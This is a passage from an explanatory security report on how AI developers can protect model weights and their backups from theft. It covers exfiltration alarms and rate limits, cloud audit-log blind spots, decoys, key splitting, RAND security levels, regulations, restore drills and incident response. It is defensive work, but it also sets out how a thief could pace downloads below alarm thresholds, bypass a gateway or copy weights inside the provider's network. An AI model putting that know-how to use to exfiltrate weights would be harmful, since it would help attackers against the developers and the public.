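| Time at 10 Gbit/s | 7 minutes | 27 minutes | 3.1 hours |
| Speed if spread over 34 days | 1.4 Mbit/s | 5.4 Mbit/s | 38 Mbit/s |

At 5.4 megabits a second, about the rate of one high-definition video stream, the thief takes 59 gigabytes a day, which would not set off an alarm with a threshold of 100 gigabytes a day.

The more a copy is legitimately read, the higher the developer has to set the alarm. In a region that serves users, each group of GPUs reads all 2 TB of the model when it starts, so the alarm has to allow for at least that much, and a thief could take the whole model in one day without triggering it. On a replica that is normally never read, the developer could set the alarm at 1 GB a day, and a thief who stayed below that would need about five and a half years to copy the model.

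*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared two kinds of volume alarm on simulated cloud activity. The simulations included 39 cases of unusually large data movement: 25 bulk database reads and 14 spikes in replication traffic. The main detection system missed all of them until the researchers added volume alarms.

| | Fixed threshold | Threshold that varies by hour |
|---|---|---|
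| Bulk reads and exports found | 22 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Replication spikes found | 2 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| False alerts from the volume alarm | 10 | 0 |

All ten false alerts came from ordinary backup traffic during the scheduled backup period. The hourly threshold avoided them by allowing more traffic at that time, which is also when a careful thief would choose to copy. Even this better alarm missed half the replication spikes. In harder simulations, with delayed logs and changing traffic patterns, it found 17 of 27 cases. These are good results for a simple method, but the researchers designed both the thefts and the normal traffic, so a real intruder might be easier or harder to detect.

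### An alarm and a hard limit

An alarm tells staff about a download but does not stop it. If a 2 TB backup is being copied at ten gigabits a second, the first 100 GB takes 80 seconds and the rest takes another 25 minutes. If the alarm goes off after that first 100 GB, someone has those 25 minutes to see it, decide that the download is not a restore, and cut off access. At LastPass, an alert took 18 days to reach the security team.

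A hard limit on outbound traffic slows the download even if nobody is watching. If the developer's network gateway sends out no more than 10 megabits a second, copying out 2 TB takes 18.5 days, which could give staff days to respond to the alarm.

The limit has to apply to the combined traffic on all outbound routes. A thief who finds a hundred routes, each with its own ten-megabit limit, can take the model in under four and a half hours. Compressing the weights to 0.5 TB also cuts the 18.5 days to less than five. And since a genuine restore to an outside site would be just as slow, somebody must be able to lift the limit, which makes that person's account a target.

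Cloud storage adds another difficulty because customers ordinarily cannot set a speed limit on a bucket. The developer has to limit the speed at its own gateway and reject any request that does not come through it. Otherwise, a thief can bypass the gateway and download from the bucket directly.

### Copying inside the provider's network

A thief can also open an account with the same cloud provider and copy the weights straight into their own bucket. The data then never passes through the developer's network, so the traffic alarms and speed limits there have no effect.

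MITRE ATT&CK's *Data from Cloud Storage* (2019), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, last revised in May 2026, suggests looking for a burst of reads by a new user or role, followed by a transfer to outside addresses. A copy between two buckets may not show up as such a transfer. The catalogue also recommends accepting requests only from expected addresses, which would block many such copies if the thief had no foothold in the developer's network.

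Read logs are more useful here than traffic measurements. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, copying a file produces two log entries, one for the read and one for the write, and the log of a large copy can name the destination bucket. An unfamiliar destination is a strong sign of theft.

The logs record less about where the request came from. If it came from another organisation's virtual machine without a public address, Google replaces the address with a generic label, so an alarm for unfamiliar locations has no location to check. But Google shows the internal address for the customer's own machines, so the label indicates that the machine belongs to somebody else. A developer could set an alarm for the label on any bucket that outsiders have no reason to read.

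Google's logs also omit the user's identity and IP address when a signed-in user downloads a file through a browser, outside Google's own administration website. The owner can see that someone downloaded the file but has to find out who it was in some other way.

### Alerts on unusual readers

AWS's *GuardDuty S3 Protection finding types* lists a high-severity alert for possible exfiltration. GuardDuty learns what is normal for each user or program, then checks who made a request, from where, for which bucket and how many times. A user who has never read from S3 before can trigger the alert, as can a familiar user connecting from an unusual location.

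A learned model of normal behaviour works best against a thief who creates a new account or signs in from an odd location. It is weaker against one using the credential of an employee who often handles backups, as at LastPass. The owner of a rarely read copy doesn't need such a model, and a simple rule that alerts on every read by anyone not on a short list may work better.

It is hard to measure how well these alerts work in practice. *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (Nandan and Brautbar, 2026) describes a system that scores events in an organisation's CloudTrail logs. Analysts reviewed only the events the system flagged, so the researchers could not estimate how many attacks it missed. Most companies can count their false alarms but have the same problem counting missed thefts.

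### Decoys

A decoy is a file, bucket or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. In principle, any use of it is a sign of an intruder, so it should cause few false alarms. The developer might put a fake model with a tempting name in the Oregon bucket.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) tested decoy storage in Amazon's cloud, where log entries arrived about 25 seconds after the activity. At ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy 31 gigabytes in that time, or 1.6% of a 2 TB model, so an automatic response could still protect most of it. The system scored 1.0 when an intruder listed the buckets or downloaded several files in one go. It scored 0.5 when the intruder listed the files, waited 20 minutes and then downloaded one, because the system groups events by time period and the wait split the activity between two periods. This made it harder to piece together what had happened,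 but the intruder had still touched a decoy.

A decoy has to be convincing. *PHANTOM* (2026) generated fake credentials and other decoys to suit a particular organisation, and estimated that three model scanners would flag 13% of them, compared with 39.1% of decoys made from a standard template. A spy who has read the company's internal documents may be harder to fool than a scanner. A fake model also needs to be about the right size, since a 2-megabyte file would stand out among 2-terabyte ones.

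Decoys are most useful against thieves who take everything or do not know what they want. A thief who knows the real file's name can ignore the decoy. Backup programs that copy whole buckets will read the decoy every night, so the owner has to exempt them from the alert, and a thief using a backup program's credential gets the same exemption.

Fake credentials can also raise an alert after a theft. If the LastPass engineer's vault had contained a fake key to another backup, the intruder might have tried it, which could have alerted the company in August.

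### Matching reads to approved restores

The most direct way to tell a theft from a restore is to compare the read log with a list of approved restores. Suppose the developer approves a restore test for Tuesday between nine and noon, in which one named server will read 2 TB. If the log shows 4 TB of reads, or reads by a second server, something is wrong, even if every request used the right credential.

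Google lets customers attach notes, such as a ticket number, to a request, and these notes appear in the log. A program can compare them with the list of approved restores. It must also check the time, the server and the amount of data, because a thief who has seen a ticket number can attach it to their own requests.

There seem to be no published measurements of how well this works, but it suits backups better than most kinds of data because there are few restores to check. It depends on people recording restores properly, including emergency ones, and on how often the comparison runs. A daily check would find a 27-minute download only after it had finished. A password company could still warn its customers in time, but an AI developer would be too late to protect the weights and could only stop the thief from taking the next model.

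### What a missing log can show

After a break-in, companies often say they have found no evidence that anyone took data. The strength of that claim depends on the logs they had.

| Read log | What follows if it shows no suspicious read |
|---|---|
| Never turned on | Nothing about whether anyone read the files |
| On, but older entries have expired | Nothing about the period before the oldest entry |
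| On, but the intruder could alter or delete it | Little, unless a separate copy agrees |
| Complete, and out of the intruder's reach | Probably nobody took the files by a route the log covers |

Even a complete log of reads from the Oregon bucket would not show the theft of a snapshot of a researcher's disk, or of weights from a running server's memory. Google also does not log reads of files that the owner has made public.

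Log expiry matters because companies can take a long time to discover a theft. The LastPass security team learned of the October alerts on 2 November. A log with Google Cloud's default 30-day limit would have gone back only to 3 October, 11 days after the copying stopped. LastPass was using Amazon, and enough of the logs survived for investigators to date the copying.

An intruder with an administrator's account can turn off read logging before copying anything. This administrative change normally leaves its own record, and GuardDuty has an alert for when someone turns off one kind of S3 access log. A gap that begins with such a change is evidence that somebody wanted to hide something. If read logging was never on, the owner probably just did not think of it or did not want to pay for it.

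Investigators can look for other traces, such as requests to decrypt the files or charges for data leaving the provider's network. A bill showing an extra 2 TB of outgoing traffic would suggest that something large had left, but it wouldn't identify the file. A normal bill is weaker evidence that nothing was copied, because a copy to another account in the same region may not add to that charge.

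According to the ICO, gaps in the developer's laptop logs left LastPass unable to establish the full extent of the first break-in. LastPass announced on 15 September that it had no evidence of access to customer data. That may still have been accurate about the first break-in, but by then the cloud storage logs covered nearly four weeks of copying.

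## How can weights stay recoverable without leaving an easy copy to steal?

Two well-separated copies are usually enough to protect a model's weights from disaster. Extra copies add little protection, but each adds about as much risk of theft as the one before. A developer can reduce that risk by encrypting its copies and dividing control of the key among several sites.

### How many copies to keep

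Let *q* be the chance that a developer loses a particular copy in a given year, and *t* the chance that someone steals it. With *n* independent copies, the chance of losing all of them is *q*^*n*, and the chance that a thief gets at least one is 1 − (1 − *t*)^*n*. The table uses invented values of 1% for *q* and 0.5% for *t*, since developers do not publish real ones.

| Copies | Chance of losing all of them | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
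|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 1.5% |

The second copy cuts the risk of total loss by 0.99 percentage points and raises the risk of theft by about 0.5, so it is worth having unless a theft would do more than twice as much harm as a loss. The third copy cuts the risk of loss by only 0.0099 points and raises the risk of theft by another 0.5, so it is worth having only if a loss would do at least 50 times as much harm as a theft. That might be true of the bookseller's order records, but not of a frontier model's weights.

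Making the second copy harder to steal strengthens the case for keeping it. If the developer reduces the chance of theft to 0.05% by encrypting that copy and storing the key elsewhere, the copy is worth having unless a theft would be at least about 20 times as harmful as a loss.

These figures assume that nothing can destroy all the copies at once. Suppose instead that one administrator's account can delete every copy, and that each year there is a 0.2% chance that an intruder uses it to do so. The chance of losing everything is then about 0.21% with two copies and 0.20% with three. Putting the second copy under a different administrator would help far more than adding a third copy under the same administrator.

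Similarly, if every copy is encrypted with the same key and there is a 0.1% chance of losing that key, the risk of losing the weights is at least 0.1%, no matter how many copies there are.

### Which checkpoints to back up

A finished model served from ten regions already has more than enough copies to survive a fire. An intruder in the production system may be able to delete all of them, but one encrypted backup under separate control is enough to recover the weights.

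A model in training needs frequent checkpoints, but most of them can stay near the GPUs. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a way to recover from some hardware faults without a checkpoint. The surviving machines recompute only the part of the training step that the fault destroyed. The developer needs a distant checkpoint only if it loses the whole site.

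Suppose a 13-week training run costs $500 million, and the site has a 1% chance per year of being destroyed, or 0.25% over the run. Without a distant copy, a disaster would on average destroy half the run's work.

| Distant copy | Average work lost in a disaster | Expected loss over the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250 million | $625,000 |
| Replaced weekly | $19 million | $48,000 |
| Replaced daily | $2.7 million | $6,900 |

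A weekly copy therefore saves about $577,000 on average, and replacing it daily saves only another $41,000. But if the copy has a 0.5% chance of theft per year, and a theft would cost $1 billion, keeping it for 13 weeks adds an expected cost of $1.25 million, which is more than it saves. Encryption that made theft ten times less likely would reduce the expected cost to $125,000, making the copy worth keeping.

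The developer needs only one distant checkpoint at a time, or two while it checks that the new one works. After training, it can delete them all except any it expects to train further.

### A register of every copy

To avoid forgetting copies, the developer can keep a register that records, for each one:

- which model and which save it contains;
- where it is, including any snapshots and replicas of that storage;
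- who is responsible for it, and which key opens it;
- its hash, a short value calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file;
- the date on which the developer will delete it.

People will forget to register copies, so the developer also has to search for unregistered ones. One simple check is to compare totals. If the register lists 224 TB of checkpoints and the storage bill shows 238 TB, the 14 TB missing from the register is the size of one full checkpoint. This check would not find a copy on a researcher's own server. Finding that copy requires searching the network for very large files.

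The register would also help a thief choose a target, as internal documents helped the LastPass intruder. Few people should be able to read all of it, and the key holders' names should be stored separately.

### Backups that production staff cannot read or delete

When a backup is kept in a separate account, the production system still has to send files there, but it does not need to read them back.

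Public-key encryption lets a production system add backups every week without being able to open earlier ones. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a file, but only the private key can decrypt it. The production system creates a new data key for each checkpoint, encrypts the checkpoint with it, then encrypts the data key with the recovery team's public key and discards the unencrypted data key. An intruder who takes over the production system can still steal the weights in use there, but not the older or unreleased models in the backup.

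The production system also needs permission to add files but not to overwrite or delete old ones. RAND lists "immutable" backup storage, which nobody can change, among baseline security controls. Like a retention lock, immutable storage also stops the developer from deleting unwanted checkpoints early. An intruder could fill the storage with corrupt files, so the recovery team should test new backups before letting old ones expire.

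### Splitting the key between sites

The developer can store the same encrypted file at three sites and split its key so that any two sites can rebuild it. A thief who breaks into one site gets an encrypted file and a useless piece of the key. With the same assumptions as before, each site has a 1% chance of destruction and a 0.5% chance of theft:

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the weights | Chance that a thief can read them |
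|---|---|---|
| One readable copy | 1% | 0.5% |
| Three readable copies | 0.0001% | 1.5% |
| Three encrypted copies, with two sites needed for the key | 0.03% | 0.0075% |

Splitting the key makes theft about 200 times less likely than keeping three readable copies. The risk of loss is higher than with three copies, but about a thirtieth of the risk with one. As with LastPass's key holders, the benefit depends on the sites having different staff and systems.

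A patient thief could steal one piece this year and another in five years. The chance of losing two pieces to thieves over ten years would be about 0.7%. If the developer replaces all three pieces each year with new ones that don't work with the old, the thief has to steal two in the same year, and the ten-year risk falls to about 0.07%.

Splitting the weights themselves is a worse idea. If each site holds a third of the file, losing any one site destroys the model, and the chance of that is almost 3% a year. A thief at one site might also get something useful. RAND warned that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities in models made up of many partly independent sub-networks.

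### Deleting copies and destroying keys

A copy with a 0.5% annual chance of theft has a 2.5% chance over five years, but only 0.12% over three months. Every copy should therefore have a deletion date, which someone must extend to keep the copy longer. The developer could still delete a backup that is needed, so the owner should get a warning first, and the latest working backup should never expire automatically.

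If each checkpoint has its own key, the developer can destroy that key to make every encrypted copy of the checkpoint unreadable, including copies in forgotten snapshots, in locked storage and on a thief's disk. If all the checkpoints share one key, the developer can't retire one this way without losing the rest.

The method fails if a copy of the key survives, and it does not affect any decrypted copy that a researcher made. Before relying on the method, the developer should try to open the retired checkpoint with every key backup it has.

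### RAND's storage measures

In 2024, RAND described the storage measures that a developer would probably need at each of its five security levels. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Where the weights may be | Controls on copies and keys |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mainly in cloud data centres | Basic encryption and a log of who gets access |
| SL2 | On a limited number of monitored servers, never on laptops | Stronger encryption, keys in a key management system, and either technical blocks on unapproved copies or regular searches for them |
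| SL3 | In a few centrally managed locations | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy; at most 20 people can make one |
| SL4 | In physically separate set-ups | Hardware limits total output to a small share of the model's size, such as 5% a year |
| SL5 | On a completely isolated network, or in special hardware that can run the model but not release it | At most 50 GB leaves the isolated network each month; nobody can recover a lost key |

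The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on the first two levels. They disagreed about how few people should have access to weights and about whether output limits were effective or even practical, so the exact numbers at the higher levels are rough guides.

The fixed SL5 limit of 50 GB a month also looks too high for smaller files. A thief could take the 0.5 TB compressed version of a trillion-weight model in ten months. The limit of 5% a year carried over from SL4 is stricter, allowing 100 GB a year for a 2 TB model. RAND recommended a large safety margin because a compressed or partial copy may be good enough for a thief.

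These limits slow recovery as much as theft. At 100 GB a year, restoring the 2 TB model through the same connection would take 20 years, so the developer must either already have a copy in a second protected set-up, which RAND allows at SL4, or carry one there on a physical device.

RAND has kept this scale, though Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) renamed the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5 in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* and added a separate scale for protecting research ideas. They note that a developer can gather its weights on secure servers, whereas ideas are spread across documents and people's memories.

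The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, has begun writing a more detailed standard. The draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), requires machines with direct access to weights to sit in isolated groups, each in a single building, with no network connection between groups. Transfers too large for the output limit must travel on encrypted physical media, and at least two people must authorise operations on the weights.

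A full 14 TB checkpoint fits on one large hard drive, so a weekly courier could keep a distant backup up to date. In a disaster, the developer would lose up to a week's work, plus any work done while the drive was in transit. RAND's 2024 rules for an isolated network would not allow this with an ordinary drive, because ordinary devices leaving the network may hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. The rules make an exception for special hardware, but RAND did not know of anyone who had built it.

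Thiergart and colleagues include availability among their goals, but their ten groups of controls omit contingency planning, the part of NIST's general security catalogue that covers backups. The omission is a gap in a first draft rather than a decision against backups. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and the task force plans to add it to existing government standards that cover recovery.

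### Keys that nobody can recover

Under RAND's rule for SL5, if someone loses a key to the weights, the data it protects "are lost forever". No helpdesk or emergency procedure may issue a replacement, because an attacker could get one by pretending to be a locked-out employee.

This conflicts with the purpose of a backup if there is only one key, but RAND accepted the conflict. Its report was about theft, and at SL5 RAND put security well ahead of keeping systems running.

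A developer can follow the rule and still recover the weights by encrypting each site's copy with a different key. Suppose each site has a 1% annual chance of being destroyed and another 1% chance of losing its key. Each copy then has about a 2% chance of being lost, and the chance of losing both of two copies is 0.04%. That is four times the 0.01% chance if keys were never lost, but still low.

The key could also be split across three sites, with pieces from two of them required for every restore, even in an emergency. Losing one piece would then not prevent a restore. RAND did not discuss whether this would satisfy its rule, but it seems consistent with the rule's purpose, provided that no single person or system can bring the pieces together.

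### What the rules require in late 2026

The European Union's code of practice is the most specific of the main rules and guidance in Europe and the United States about recording where weights are. The code is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission could start enforcing against them on 2 August 2026.

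The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to developers of the most advanced models. It asks for "an adequate level of cybersecurity" throughout a model's life, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. It also asks companies that sign to keep a secure internal register of all devices and locations that hold the weights, and to strongly encrypt stored weights, with the keys in secure hardware. A company may use different measures if they achieve the same aims.

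The duty to protect weights lasts until the company publishes or securely deletes them, so it covers an old checkpoint in a backup. But a register of locations doesn't have to list every copy, so sixteen checkpoints in one bucket could appear as a single entry, without deletion dates.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. The law lets each company choose its measures and does not require a register or a backup.

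US federal guidance is voluntary and more general. Guo and Tomlinson recommend keeping a history of who used each model and version, and requiring a person's approval for critical actions. They cover checkpoints for recovering from hardware failure, but do not propose a register of copies or separate control of backups. The public could comment on their draft until 25 September 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, expects that the final version may appear in government contracts, which would make it binding on some companies.

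Another NIST draft, on cybersecurity and AI, urges organisations to keep inventories of their models, access keys and datasets, according to Farmer and Abutouq. A company could list a model correctly in such an inventory and still not know that 40 copies of it exist. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without releasing them.

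A separate list of controls from RAND, a nongovernmental organization, includes regular backups of weights in secure locations, partly to prevent theft. That reason is mistaken, because a backup helps the owner recover after a theft or deletion but gives thieves another target. The list also includes a central inventory, but only of production models, which would leave out most checkpoints.

Developers can therefore largely choose how to protect backups. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* describes the result as improvised sets of controls with no consistent, proven basis for checking them.

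### A restore drill

A backup that nobody has restored may not work. But a test restore produces a readable copy of the weights, so the developer needs to plan the end of the test as carefully as the beginning. For example, if the developer test-restored its encrypted 2 TB backup in Oregon, it would create a readable copy even though the backup's key is split between three sites.

| Time | What happens |
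|---|---|
| A week before | An engineer requests a restore of one file to a named test server. Two other people approve it and register the temporary copy, with noon on the day of the drill as its deletion deadline. |
| 9:00 | The engineer receives a credential that can read only that file and expires at noon. The server can connect only to the backup storage and the key holders' system. |
| 9:00 to 9:27 | The server downloads the encrypted file at ten gigabits a second. |
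| 9:30 | Key holders at two sites confirm the request by phone, then send their pieces. The server combines them in memory. |
| 9:35 to 9:52 | The server decrypts the file onto a disk that it encrypts with a temporary key, which exists only in its memory. |
| 9:52 to 10:09 | The server calculates the file's hash, and the engineer compares it with the one in the register. |
| 10:10 to 10:40 | The server loads the weights onto 11 GPUs and runs a set of test questions. The engineer compares the answers with those recorded when the developer made the backup. |
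| 10:45 | The engineer clears the GPUs' memory and switches off the server, which destroys the temporary key. |
| 11:00 | A second person cancels the credential, confirms that nobody took a snapshot of the server's disk, and checks that the log shows only one 2 TB download. They then close the register entry. |

Clearing the GPUs is a separate step because, as Guo and Tomlinson warn, a GPU's next user may be able to read data left in its memory. The weights are readable for about 70 minutes in each drill, so four drills a year would expose them for less than five hours, compared with all year for a readable standby copy.

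For a training checkpoint, the engineer should also resume training from it for a few steps, because a model can answer questions correctly even if its optimiser data is damaged.

This drill shows that the file and the keys work, but not that the developer could recover in a hurry. The technical work took less than two hours, but approval was given a week in advance. At least one drill a year should be unannounced, with one key holder unavailable and the usual login system switched off. This would also check whether the instructions and phone numbers staff need are stored on the system they are trying to restore.

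### After a suspected theft

The developer should first cut off the intruder's access and copy the logs to a place the intruder can't reach. It should then list every secret the intruder could have obtained, without waiting for proof that they did.

| What the intruder reached | What to presume stolen |
|---|---|
| A code repository | Every secret in it, including encrypted ones |
| An employee's computer or password vault | Every secret the employee could open there, any piece of a split key, and saved login cookies |
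| A cloud administrator's account | Every file and key the account could use, or could give itself permission to use |
| One of the three backup sites | The encrypted file and that site's piece of the key |

LastPass left its storage key unchanged because the stolen copy was encrypted. A developer should assume that the intruder will find the key that decrypts such a copy, and replace the storage key too. Staff must generate the new keys on computers the intruder has not touched and must not store them in a vault the intruder may be reading. If a thief has only one piece of a split key, replacing all the pieces at once makes the stolen piece useless.

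The developer then has to re-encrypt any copy it wants to keep if a suspect key can open it, starting with unreleased models. Sixteen full checkpoints come to 224 TB, which would take about 50 hours just to read at ten gigabits a second. If the developer needs only the latest three, it can delete the rest and finish reading in a little over nine hours. Before re-encrypting each file, it should check the file against the hash in the register, in case the intruder altered the file.

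Re-encryption protects only the developer's copies, so the remaining danger depends on what the thief has:

| What the thief has | What the developer can still do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| An access key, but no files | Cancel the key | Nothing, if the logs are complete |
| An encrypted file, but not its key | Destroy every copy of the old key after re-encrypting its own files | The thief keeps the file and can use it if a copy of the key turns up |
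| An encrypted file and perhaps its key | The same, while preparing for the thief to use the model | The theft of the model, if the thief does have the key |
| Readable weights | Limit the harm | The thief can run, change or share the model indefinitely |

In the last two cases, the developer should warn the government and anyone the model could help an attacker harm. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for example, the developer can use its own copy to look for flaws the thief is likely to find, and tell the software's makers. It should also retest the safeguards on its public service, because someone with the weights can search privately for prompts that defeat those safeguards, then try them on the developer's other models.

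Investigators may never establish whether the thief had the key. Replacing keys and re-encrypting a few checkpoints takes only days, so the developer should do both even on weak evidence. Publicly announcing a theft or withdrawing a model is much more disruptive, and withdrawing it would not affect the stolen copy.
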